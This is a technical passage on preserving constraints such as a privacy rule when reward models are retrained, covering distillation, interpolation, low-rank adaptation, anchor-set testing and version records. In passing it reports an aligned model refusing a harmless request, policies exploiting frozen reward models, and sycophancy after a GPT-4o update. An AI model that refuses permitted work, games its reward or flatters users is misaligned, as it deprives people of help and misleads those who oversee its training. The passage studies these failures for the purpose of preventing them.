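$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\mu\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\Big[\big(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{old}}\big)^2\Big],\qquad \Delta=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

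Using gaps instead of raw scores removes each version's arbitrary offset. The penalty also discourages changes in spread, at least on the stored pairs. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) used a squared loss on such gaps for a different purpose, to train a policy to match a reward model. They point out that a developer can compute the target scores once, in advance, and needs no preference labels. The support company would get the same benefits. It could write conversations about invented customers, score them with the old version, and store one number per pair.

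The absence of labels is also the method's weakness, because the penalty holds the model to the old version's scores whether or not they were right. If the old version scored a leaking answer half a point above a refusal, every step that corrects this mistake increases the penalty.

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) sought to minimise a text classifier's ordinary training loss while capping the number of negative flips, which are examples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. A count of flips has no useful gradient, so they instead penalised the KL divergence between the old and new models' predicted probabilities. They applied this penalty only to examples that were currently negative flips, so the new model was not penalised for correcting the old one's errors.

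They tested this by replacing BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for classification, on seven tasks.

| Replacement model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With distillation | Vote of five new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, new random seed | 4.31% | 2.99% | 1.90% |
| Larger BERT | 4.57% | 2.91% | 3.63% |

The figures are average rates of negative flips. Distillation lowered the average in both cases, but in the same-size update the rate rose on two of the seven tasks, from 3.56% to 4.32% on one of them. A majority vote of five new models lowered the average in that update more than distillation did, without using any information from the old model. This suggests that many flips come from random variation between training runs and have little to do with lost knowledge.

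A reward model should be penalized before its ranking of a pair flips, because a penalty applied only to flips would let the refusal's lead shrink from three points to 0.1. The company could instead apply the squared penalty to every stored pair on which the old version agreed with a settled human label.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) tried distillation on a language model that evaluates actions in words. Without it, every training run eventually collapsed to a score of zero. A KL penalty for moving away from the initial model prevented the collapse, but the longer training this allowed improved final performance only slightly.

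### Holding on to old judgements and learning new ones

The weight $\mu$ determines both how much the new version retains and how much it can learn. Suppose the old version scored refusals three points above answers on both ordinary privacy pairs and pairs about joint account holders. The company now lets joint holders hear about each other's orders, and 90% of the new labels on those pairs favour answering. It has no new labels on ordinary privacy pairs, but the other new data favour detail, so the rest of the loss falls by 0.05 for each point that the refusal's lead on ordinary privacy pairs narrows.

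| Weight $\mu$ | Refusal's lead on privacy pairs | Refusal's lead on joint-account pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.75 | 0.45 |
| What the company wants | 3 | −2.2 |

No single penalty weight does well on both the new joint-account rule and the privacy rule. With the weak penalty, the reward model learns most of the joint-account rule but loses most of its margin on privacy. With the strong penalty, it keeps the privacy rule but still favours refusing joint account holders, which contradicts nine out of ten of the new labels.

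The company should limit change selectively, by leaving the joint-account pairs out of the stored set and applying a strong penalty to the rest. This requires knowing which judgements are still right, and holding all the weights or scores close to the old version does not provide that information. The same problem affects weight interpolation and low-rank adaptation, which have their own settings for how much of the update to accept.

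### Averaging the weights of two versions

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, use a remarkably simple formula:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The new model starts from the old weights and is trained on the old and new data together. Its weights are then mixed with the old ones. Mixing needs no examples, and a developer can try ten values of the mixing weight $\alpha$ without retraining, though choosing among them requires a test set.

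In the toy model, mixing the weights from before and after ordinary fine-tuning with $\alpha=0.3$ gives a $w_d$ of 3.52 and puts the leaking answer back below the refusal, at −0.48. The predicted preference for detail drops only from 99% to 97%. Scores in a real network don't change linearly between two sets of weights, so the result could be better or worse.

Schumann and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that sort virtual-assistant requests, banking questions, and news articles. The table shows negative flips after they added more data of the same kind.

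| Task | Retrained from the original base model | Fine-tuned from the old version | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | 3.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Banking | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| News | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% |

The interpolated models were about as accurate as the fully retrained ones. Distillation did about as well as interpolation on two of the tasks but left 1.5% negative flips on banking. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the old predictions, also did about as well on those two tasks but left 1.2% on banking. Averaging four new models before mixing in the old one reduced the negative flip rates on the three tasks further, to 0.9%, 0.6% and 1.1%, but took four times as much training.

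Interpolation works only if the weights of the two versions are close together. When Schumann and colleagues trained the new model from the original base instead of from the old version, it ended up three times as far from the old weights, and the interpolated models were inaccurate. Bai's and Meta's teams restart from a base model each round, so they would have to stop doing that before they could use interpolation. Wolf and colleagues, who also restarted each round, saw no clear gain from averaging the parameters of their smaller reward models. If the new base model has a different architecture, as in *HPSv3++*, the old and new weights don't correspond and can't be averaged.

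New categories were also harder. The old classifier had not been trained on them, and the mixture's accuracy on them dropped towards zero once the old weights dominated. When a fourth news topic was added to three, interpolation left 3.6% negative flips, no better than the 3.5% from full retraining. Interpolating with an old reward model that had not been trained on a new privacy rule would probably reduce accuracy on that rule in the same way.

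### Freezing the old weights and training a small addition

Low-rank adaptation keeps the old weight matrix $\psi_0$ fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$\psi=\psi_0+\psi_B\,\psi_A$$

Here $\psi_B$ has only $r$ columns and $\psi_A$ only $r$ rows, and the number $r$, called the rank, is small.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of $r=16$ means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because $\psi_B$ starts at zero, the adapted model is at first identical to the old one. Deleting the correction restores the old model exactly.

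*FLoRA* applies this approach to robots that must learn a new style without losing their original task. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning on few preferences can undermine that task. A simulated arm had learned to close a drawer, and its reward model was then fine-tuned on 200 synthetic preferences for closing it from the right. Afterwards, only a narrow region of the arm's possible movements still earned a high reward. A policy trained on this reward model could learn to avoid the left side of the drawer but fail to close it.

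The researchers compared methods on six simulated tasks with two amounts of feedback each. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the lowest return on the original task in 11 of the 12 settings. In the button-pressing task with 200 preferences, it averaged 210, while low-rank adaptation averaged 1,044 without the old data, about the same as the 1,035 from training on old and new preferences together. Results varied widely between runs.

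They also trained a real four-legged robot to follow a person while staying on one side. The robot reached its goal in 65% of 20 trials after low-rank adaptation and in 10% after ordinary fine-tuning. These success rates probably overstate the difference between the methods. Success meant coming within half a metre of the goal, and the average closest distance was 0.59 metres with one method and 0.61 with the other, so many of the failures after fine-tuning must have been narrow.

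Here too, retaining the original skill traded off against learning the new style. On the drawer task with 200 preferences, the low-rank method kept more of the original skill than ordinary fine-tuning but learned much less of the new style. In a test on a simulated runner, giving the correction more weight improved the style but lowered the return on the original task.

Old scores can still change when the old weights are frozen, because every score also passes through the correction. The harmful update in the toy model changed a single weight, which a rank-one correction could do. Bhandari and colleagues also trained only small added matrices, and their policies still partly forgot earlier goals on some datasets. A low rank reduces overfitting when new preferences are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will retain any particular rule.

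### The nearest tests on language reward models

Le and colleagues compared several ways of limiting change in language reward models, in the experiments where a large model learns from a smaller one's labels. Each limit kept the model close to its pretrained starting point rather than to an earlier reward model, and the tests used preference datasets the model had never trained on, so they measured something slightly different from retention.

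Representation anchoring, their own method, penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The table shows how many accuracy points an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained over its smaller teacher after training on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness preferences.

| Limit on change | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
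|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond rank-16 adaptation | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Rank reduced to 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Representation anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every limit improved accuracy on both unfamiliar datasets. The two penalties also improved it on the training distribution, so limiting change doesn't always impede new learning, perhaps because it stops the model from fitting the teacher's mistakes. But too much restraint hurt performance, and the weakest of three anchoring strengths between 0.0001 and 0.01 did best on every measure.

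Anchoring added about 14% to training time in one representative run. It didn't always help, since a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data. To test retention, a researcher could anchor to last round's reward model instead of the pretrained copy and, after each update, measure accuracy on a set of examples that test the constraints.

### Keeping the constraint in a separate frozen model

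The most direct protection is to take the constraint out of the model that changes. The company trains a privacy penalty model $c_1$ once, freezes it, and retrains only the reward model $r_t$ in each round $t$:

$$r_t(x,y)-\lambda\,c_1(x,y)$$

The penalty for a given response then stays the same, however many new pairs about tone or billing the company adds. The company has to store only the penalty model and its settings, but it still has to correct scale shifts in the reward model, which can outweigh the penalty.

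A frozen penalty model can still become inaccurate on new kinds of output. *HPSv3++* warns that a frozen reward model's scores become miscalibrated as the generator's outputs move away from the reward model's training data. Hong and colleagues saw a policy exploit a frozen reward model despite its high benchmark accuracy. Suppose $c_1$ learned from examples of leaks that state a name and a street address. If a later assistant says that the other customer lives in the blue house behind the station, $c_1$ might score this as harmless. The old test pairs would not reveal the error, because a frozen model's accuracy on a fixed test set never changes. Detecting it requires new examples of violations.

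A written rule has a similar limit. Retraining the reward model doesn't affect a program that searches responses for addresses in the customer database, but the program will miss a home identified only by a description, such as "the blue house."

When the company finds such a gap, it can leave $c_1$ unchanged, train a second penalty model $c_2$ on the new leaks, and apply the larger of the two penalties. As long as both use the same scale, training $c_2$ cannot weaken the original rule. But false alarms accumulate as models are added. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and their errors are independent, six of them together flag nearly 6%. A rule that the company has withdrawn also stays in force until someone removes it or retrains the model that contains it. The joint-account exception would therefore require changing $c_1$, with the same risk of forgetting that freezing was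 meant to avoid.

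## Testing a new reward model against the old one

None of these methods guarantees that a particular rule survives an update, so the support company has to check each new reward model before training the assistant against it. The most informative check is to score the same examples with both versions and compare the results pair by pair.

### Building an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of prompts, responses and settled labels that every version of the reward model scores but never trains on. The support company divides its set into slices, one for each constraint, because pooled accuracy would hide that a new version had forgotten one. The privacy slice pairs responses that refuse to share private information with responses that leak it. Another slice might cover responses that promise refunds the company doesn't give.

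The violations have to be written or saved on purpose because the trained assistant produces so few. It leaks in 0.06% of its responses to tempting prompts, so collecting 300 leaks from it would take about 500,000 responses. The test can use leaks from earlier assistants, as well as safe answers to which an editor has added an invented customer's address. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made bad answers in similar ways for *RewardBench 2*, their public benchmark of 1,865 prompts. They told language models to insert subtle factual errors into some answers. They generated others from a slightly reworded prompt, so that the answers missed the point of the original question.

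Most of the test prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest. Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time, instead of 50% with only two responses. The support company could compare each refusal with three responses that leak different things: a full address, an order history, and a hint such as "the blue house behind the station".

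The privacy slice also needs pairs in which a customer asks for their own address and the refusal is the worse response, because a reward model that favoured every refusal would get all the leak pairs right.

Test labels need more care than training labels, because a wrong test label can make an improvement look like a failure. Malik and colleagues kept a factuality label only if two language models independently agreed on it, and they checked every mathematics and safety example by hand. The support company could ask three people to judge each pair against the current written rule and drop any pair they disagree on.

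Keeping the anchor set separate from the training data takes more than a random split, which can put two pairs with the same prompt on opposite sides. All pairs from one prompt or template should stay together, and near copies have to be removed. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations to make sure that none overlapped. Anchor pairs also must not influence the model indirectly, as they would if the company used them to choose the mixing weight for two versions of it.

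### Counting negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced negative flips, the correct judgements that an update breaks, as a measure for image classifiers. Their negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{\text{number of negative flips}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of test examples. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the same name but divide only by the examples that the old version got right. That gives the chance that the update breaks something that used to work.

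Suppose 60 of the 1,000 pairs in the company's anchor set test the privacy rule, and the new reward model raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91%.

| | All pairs | Privacy slice | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| Old version correct | 900 | 57 | 843 |
| Negative flips | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Positive flips | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| New version correct | 910 | 27 | 883 |
| Flip rate, all pairs | 4.0% | 50.0% | 1.1% |
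| Flip rate, pairs the old version got right | 4.4% | 52.6% | 1.2% |

Accuracy on the privacy slice has fallen from 95% to 45%, which is worse than guessing.

Some flips happen even when nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images with no gain in accuracy. The support company can measure how often this happens with its own reward model by retraining the old model on the old data with a new seed. If that flips two privacy pairs, the seed can't explain 30 flips after an update.

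### Telling a loss from chance

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the pairs on which one version is right and the other wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For the whole anchor set it is $10^2/90=1.1$, so the one-point gain could easily be luck. For the privacy slice it is 30. With counts this lopsided it's safer to calculate the probability directly. The chance that 30 flips all go the same way is $2\times(1/2)^{30}$, about two in a billion.

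The test is weak when a slice has few flips. If all the flips are negative, five give a p-value of 6.3% and six give 3.1%, so the new model could get five more of the 60 privacy pairs wrong without the result being significant at the usual 5% level. Testing many slices makes false alarms likely. With 30 independent slices and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 79%. The test also measures only the net change, so 30 negative flips and 30 positive ones give a statistic of zero. For a rule as serious as privacy, a person should read every negative flip whatever the test result.

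A slice with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

which is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Sixty pairs without an error are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%. To get the bound down to 1% the company needs 300 pairs, and for 0.1% it needs 3,000. These numbers assume independent examples drawn from the cases that matter. Sixty variations on one template are worth far fewer than sixty trials, and leaks that staff have invented may not resemble the leaks a future assistant would produce.

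### A sequence of tests

The company can start with the tests that take the least work and stop at the first serious failure. Slice accuracy takes the least, since it needs only the scores for the anchor pairs. It shows which pairs have reversed, but not how much the score gaps in the other pairs have shrunk.

Comparing margins reveals rules that have weakened even though the model still prefers the refusal. For each anchor pair, the company subtracts the leak's score from the refusal's under both the old and new models. It should look at the weakest tenth of the pairs as well as the average, because the average can rise while many pairs get worse.

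The Ties section of Malik and colleagues' benchmark includes a margin test for questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gap between the best- and worst-scored right answers. Suppose three equally good refusals score 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6, and a leak scores 0.4. All the refusals beat the leak, but the wording of a refusal can change its score by up to 1.6 points, while avoiding the leak may add only 0.6. Doubling every score would not change that comparison, so the test is convenient to use across versions.

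Raw margins depend on the scale of the scores. A lead that grows from three points to six may mean that the new model applies a rule more strongly, or only that every gap has doubled. The next test therefore compares the offset and spread of the scores, separately for each slice and for ordinary responses, because scores don't always stretch evenly. If there is a penalty model, this test should also check that known violations still score above zero.

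Two versions can have identical offsets and spreads and still rank responses differently, because swapping the scores of two responses changes neither. (Maximum mean discrepancy has the same blind spot.) To check the ranking, the company saves 16 responses to each of 500 ordinary prompts and has both versions order them. Kendall's tau measures the agreement for each prompt:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

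Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so if the old and new reward models order 12 of those pairs differently, Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.8. This test needs no labels and covers behaviour for which nobody has written a test slice. It doesn't show which model is right, so annotators have to read the responses that moved furthest in the ranking.

Rank agreement gives the same weight to a swap at the bottom of the list as to one at the top. If only the two best responses trade places, $\tau$ is still 0.98, even though the top-ranked response has changed. Best-of-$n$ selection tests the top-ranked responses directly. Each version selects its highest-scoring response from the saved set, and annotators compare the selected responses without knowing which version chose which.

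Best-of-n selection also magnifies rare faults. If 1% of an assistant's responses to tempting prompts contain a leak and the new reward model scores leaks highest, best-of-16 will choose a leak for about 15% of those prompts and best-of-100 for about 63%. If only 0.06% of responses contain a leak, best-of-16 will choose one for about 1% of the prompts, which the test could miss, so the company should add saved leaks to the candidates.

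The last test is a short training run, because training changes what the policy writes, while best-of-$n$ can only choose among existing responses. The company trains one copy of the assistant against each reward model, from the same checkpoint and with the same settings, and has people or an independent judge compare the results. This can reveal responses that grow longer, odd formatting or an exploit that no saved response contained.

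A run that is too short may mislead, as it would have with Wang, Zhang and colleagues' reward-model edits. It also won't show that the reward model has lost its privacy rule if the assistant never leaks. The company could also start a run from the original assistant, which leaks on 20% of tempting prompts, and use only prompts of that kind. With 512 responses per step, the first step would contain about 100 leaks, and the company could see right away whether training makes them rarer.

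### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

The more demanding tests would be unnecessary if accuracy on fixed pairs predicted the quality of the resulting policy. For best-of-$n$, accuracy predicts this quite well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

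Reinforcement learning gave different results. When an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with PPO against 17 of the reward models, the worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced much the same results. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different set of prompts. If an update moves the support company's reward model to a new base, the assistant could therefore get worse even if accuracy rises on every slice.

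Newer results mostly agree. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement, as scored by another reward model, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37 for three benchmarks of personal preferences, across both best-of-$n$ and PPO. All of these values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked only six reward models. If so, none of the correlations is distinguishable from zero. In *R-Align* (2026), two language-model judges had similar scores on three benchmarks, but the policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

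The pattern isn't new. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on the original RewardBench. In robotics, by contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of simulated robots trained with it. But it measured accuracy by how close the predicted rewards were to the true ones, which is stricter than checking whether pairs are ranked correctly.

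Shang and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak correlations. In their simplified model, training pushes up a response at a rate proportional to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy gives 10% probability to a mediocre response with a reward of 0.8, 0.1% to the best response with a reward of 1, and the rest to responses with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82, so the mediocre and best responses have advantages of 1.62 and 1.82. But training pushes up the mediocre response 89 times as strongly because it is a hundred times as common. Training can then stall near the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gave that response a low score would be less accurate but would produce a better policy sooner.

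They therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y_r)<\max\big\{r(x,y_c),\;\bar V(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt. A rejected response that scores below this average is unlikely to become more common, so ranking it above the chosen one does little harm. This measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well.

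The support company could add it to its tests. A lost privacy rule may still matter even if the assistant now rarely leaks private information. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on responses the policy rarely produces have little effect on training, but the proof covers only a limited training time, and the responses must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. The proof also no longer applies if the company restarts from the original assistant.

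Malik and colleagues say that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training, and the same seems true of accuracy on anchor sets. A large drop on a constraint slice is a good reason to reject a new reward model, but a one-point gain in overall accuracy does little to justify adopting it.

### How often updates break things

Most measurements of negative flips come from models that classify or answer questions rather than from reward models. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) replaced the language model underneath several task-specific systems and retrained each system in the same way. They found more negative flips when the overall gain was small. They calculated the rate as a share of all examples, and the last column of the table recalculates it as a share of the examples the old version got right.

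| Benchmark | Update | Accuracy | Flips, share of all | Flips, share of old correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (language understanding) | Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| HellaSwag | Phi 1 to 1.5 | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| PIQA (everyday reasoning) | Llama 1 to 2 | 74.9% → 74.8% | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| PIQA | Phi 1 to 1.5 | 59.0% → 74.7% | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 34.7% |
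| GSM8K | Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% → 30.0% | 2.0% | 58.9% |

The choice of denominator partly explains the finding. An old model with few correct answers has few that can become wrong, so big improvements on weak models produce few flips as a share of all answers. On PIQA the difference nearly disappears in the last column, and on GSM8K it reverses. The first row still matters for the support company because retraining rounds usually bring small gains. The Llama system's accuracy on HellaSwag barely changed, but one in seven of its previously correct answers became wrong.

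Alignment training also makes some responses worse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, compared policies before and after PPO or DPO and counted a negative flip whenever a judge rated the new response to a prompt worse than the old one. For example, one aligned model declined to list the toughest questions in the world, a request its predecessor had answered. The rates were high but depended heavily on the judge. For DPO on UltraFeedback, the rate was 24.1% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 55.9% with a reward model. Two responses sampled from an unchanged policy would also differ in quality, so some of these flips are noise. A company that compares assistants prompt by prompt after a short training run needs a control run to measure this noise.

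The proposed remedy adds a training penalty for moving away from the earlier policy, but only on prompts where a flip has occurred. As measured with Llama 3 70B, this cut DPO's negative flips from 53.2% to 31.3% on a Chinese dataset about values, but PPO's only from 19.4% to 19.0% on HH-RLHF. For PPO, flips are identified using the reward model. If a new reward model had forgotten the privacy rule, replacing a refusal with a leak would count as an improvement, and the penalty would not apply.

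Testing would take less work if the company could predict which examples an update will break and check only those. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that could predict this across six benchmarks and six updates of open language models. They tried the models' confidence in their answers and several measures of how far the update had shifted the output probabilities or the internal activations. No signal worked best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the best guide. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, it ranked an answer the update broke as riskier than an unbroken one 82 to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Identifying those questions requires labels, however, and on all questions the figure fell to 59 to 63%. For harder mathematics and for programming, shifts in probability more often helped.

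On MMLU-Pro, the broken answers were largely ones the old model had been unsure about, but on a set of programming problems, low confidence in the old model predicted flips about as well as guessing. Sheng and Lu didn't study reward models, but retesting only the pairs that a reward model ranked by narrow margins also looks unsafe, since in one of Bhandari and colleagues' runs the most confidently ranked pairs lost the most.

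### Comparing a reward model before and after new data

The study closest to what the support company needs is *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), which compares two versions of an actual reward model. Both are small open models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier one was trained on three general datasets, and the later one on those three plus Anthropic's HH-RLHF. *SEAL* scored all 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs with both models and sorted the pairs into four groups. It also used GPT-4 Turbo to label the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, as a check on the human labels.

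| Outcome | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong before, right after | 26% | 74% |
| Right before, wrong after (negative flip) | 8% | 47% |
| Wrong before and after | 18% | 34% |

Accuracy rose from 57% to 74%, but the update reversed about one in seven of the pairs the earlier model had ranked correctly. These pairs came from the later model's own training data. The last column suggests that many of the reversals involve doubtful labels, which is a good reason to settle the labels of an anchor set before counting flips on it.

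Revel and colleagues also measured what the scores reward. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and breaches of privacy, and a regression estimated how many points each feature adds:

$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, $\alpha_i$ captures whatever the two responses to prompt $i$ have in common, and $\beta_\tau$ is the feature's imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before the new data to +2.09 after it, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The overall range of scores was similar in the two models, so a change of scale doesn't explain the rise. For the support company, the imprint of "reveals another customer's data" would be useful to track from version to version. A move from −3 to −0.5 would show that the penalty for revealing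 data had weakened, even if the model still ranked most pairs correctly.

Another of their measures is less suitable. They treat the scores of the chosen and rejected responses as the coordinates of an arrow and record the angle by which retraining turns it. Adding two points to both scores turns an arrow at (1, 0) by 34 degrees but leaves the gap between the scores, and so the preference, unchanged. The company would have to centre the scores before using this measure.

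*SEAL* tests both versions on the newly added dataset, so it shows how well the later model learned that data. Measuring forgetting would require the same four-way table for the three older datasets or an anchor set. When Revel and colleagues rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model disagreed with the human labels more often. A privacy slice should copy this experiment by including leaks written in a warm and cheerful voice.

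### Where anchor sets fall short

An anchor set can become dated in two ways. Its violations were either produced by earlier assistants or made up when the set was written, and a new assistant may leak information in a way that resembles none of them. Its labels can also become wrong when the rules change. Once the company lets joint account holders hear about each other's orders, a reward model that learns the new rule will show negative flips on every pair where the refusal is still labeled as better. The company should relabel or retire those pairs, add new ones every round, and score the old reward model on the additions too, so that it has a baseline for the new model's scores. Reporting results on the original pairs separately keeps them comparable with earlier rounds.

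Choosing between models by their scores on a test also optimises against that test. If a team trains 20 candidate reward models, each with a true accuracy of 95% on leaks, and picks the one that scores best on a 300-pair slice, the winner will score about 97% by luck alone, assuming the models' errors are independent. Something similar may have happened with public benchmarks. Leading reward models score 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. The new benchmark is harder by design, but Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark. They suggest that developers may have fitted their models to the first version.

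A more direct kind of leakage happens when engineers find a failed anchor pair and write training pairs just like it. The score on that slice then recovers, but the reward model may not have relearned the rule that the slice tests. The company can keep a second anchor set that nobody sees until the release decision, and write new anchor pairs whenever it trains on something close to the old ones.

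Finally, slices test only the constraints that somebody has named. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The rank and best-of-$n$ tests can catch some of the problems that slices miss, because they use ordinary responses and need no list of rules. Annotators who read the hundred responses whose rank rose most under the new version may notice problems that nobody had thought to forbid, such as flattery or a new tendency to guess order dates.

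## Version records, release and rollback

Comparing two reward models is useful only if the company knows exactly what each one consisted of. It needs to record more than the weights, because the reward that reaches the assistant also depends on how the score is processed afterwards. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts prompts, rubrics, thresholds, normalisation and the method of combining scores as parts of the reward function, and recommends versioning them with the model.

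### What identifies a version

For a reward model that it trains itself, the support company needs to record at least the following.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Data snapshot | Shows which privacy pairs were in training and how often each was repeated |
| Labelling instructions | Needed to tell a forgotten rule from a changed one |
| Base model | Affects which responses score highly, even with identical preference pairs |
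| Seed | Needed to repeat a run and to estimate how many flips come from chance |
| Training code and settings | A small change in regularisation or training length can change the spread of scores |
| Normalisation constants | Put the scores on the scale for which the company chose its penalty weight |
| Weight of each scorer | Decides the outcome when two scorers disagree |
| Thresholds | Set the border between permitted and forbidden responses |
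| Anchor-set results, pair by pair | Give the next version something to be compared with |

Changing the base model can change a reward model's values, which is easy to overlook when the newer base seems better. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different base models, controlling the source and amount of preference data, and found that they inherited different values. Malik and colleagues scored responses from eight language models and found that reward models tend to rate their own base model's outputs slightly higher, whatever data they trained on. A company that changes the base and the data in the same round can't tell which one changed the scores.

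The scaling constants matter most when somebody restores an old version in a hurry. Suppose the round-five reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 3 and the round-six model's had 1.5, and the company restores the round-five weights but leaves the round-six constant in the code. An answer that leaks private information and scores three points above a refusal for helpfulness used to gain $3/3=1$ after scaling, and now gains $3/1.5=2$. With a privacy penalty of 1.3, leaking now earns more total reward than refusing, although it earned less under the original round-five setup.

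The company should also keep the weights themselves rather than rely on rebuilding them. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, so retraining may not give identical weights even with the same seed. And if customers have had their data deleted, the original training set no longer exists.

### Scorers behind a provider's interface

When the scorer is a language model accessed through a provider's API, the company has no weights to keep, so the record needs the exact prompt and rubric, the model identifier, the decoding settings and the dates of use. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) provides a good example of such a record. It requested a dated snapshot wherever the provider offered one, which in April and May 2026 meant OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google. It presents its results for the other providers' models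 as valid for the dates of access, since those models may change without notice.

Fixing the snapshot helps, but scores can still change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a provider can change how it serves a fixed snapshot. It also compared two snapshots of a GPT model on the same items and found that 27.3% of the top 30% of the ranking changed. When the newer snapshot scored everything twice, 18.2% changed between runs, so the change of version accounts for about nine points. Noise also differs between versions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one of two neighbouring versions of Claude Sonnet gave a different verdict on about 5% of items when asked again, and the other on about 15%. The company should therefore score its anchor set at least twice with the old version before attributing a difference to the new one.

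A team cannot correct for updates in advance by assuming that judges get steadily stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked at five version changes in essay scoring and found that the size and direction of the effect varied even within one model family. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised agreement by 0.025 to 0.059, and moving to 4.6 lowered it by 0.090 to 0.128.

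The company can also cause such a shift itself by editing the prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by rescoring responses with the same model and the same 0-to-4 scale but a harsher scoring prompt. There, the provider's content filter blocked the scoring of three of 1,498 items from one dataset, and the code reused their earlier scores. Such a fallback rule belongs in the support company's record too. If a filter blocked responses containing personal data, and the code gave unscored responses a neutral zero, leaks would go unpenalized.

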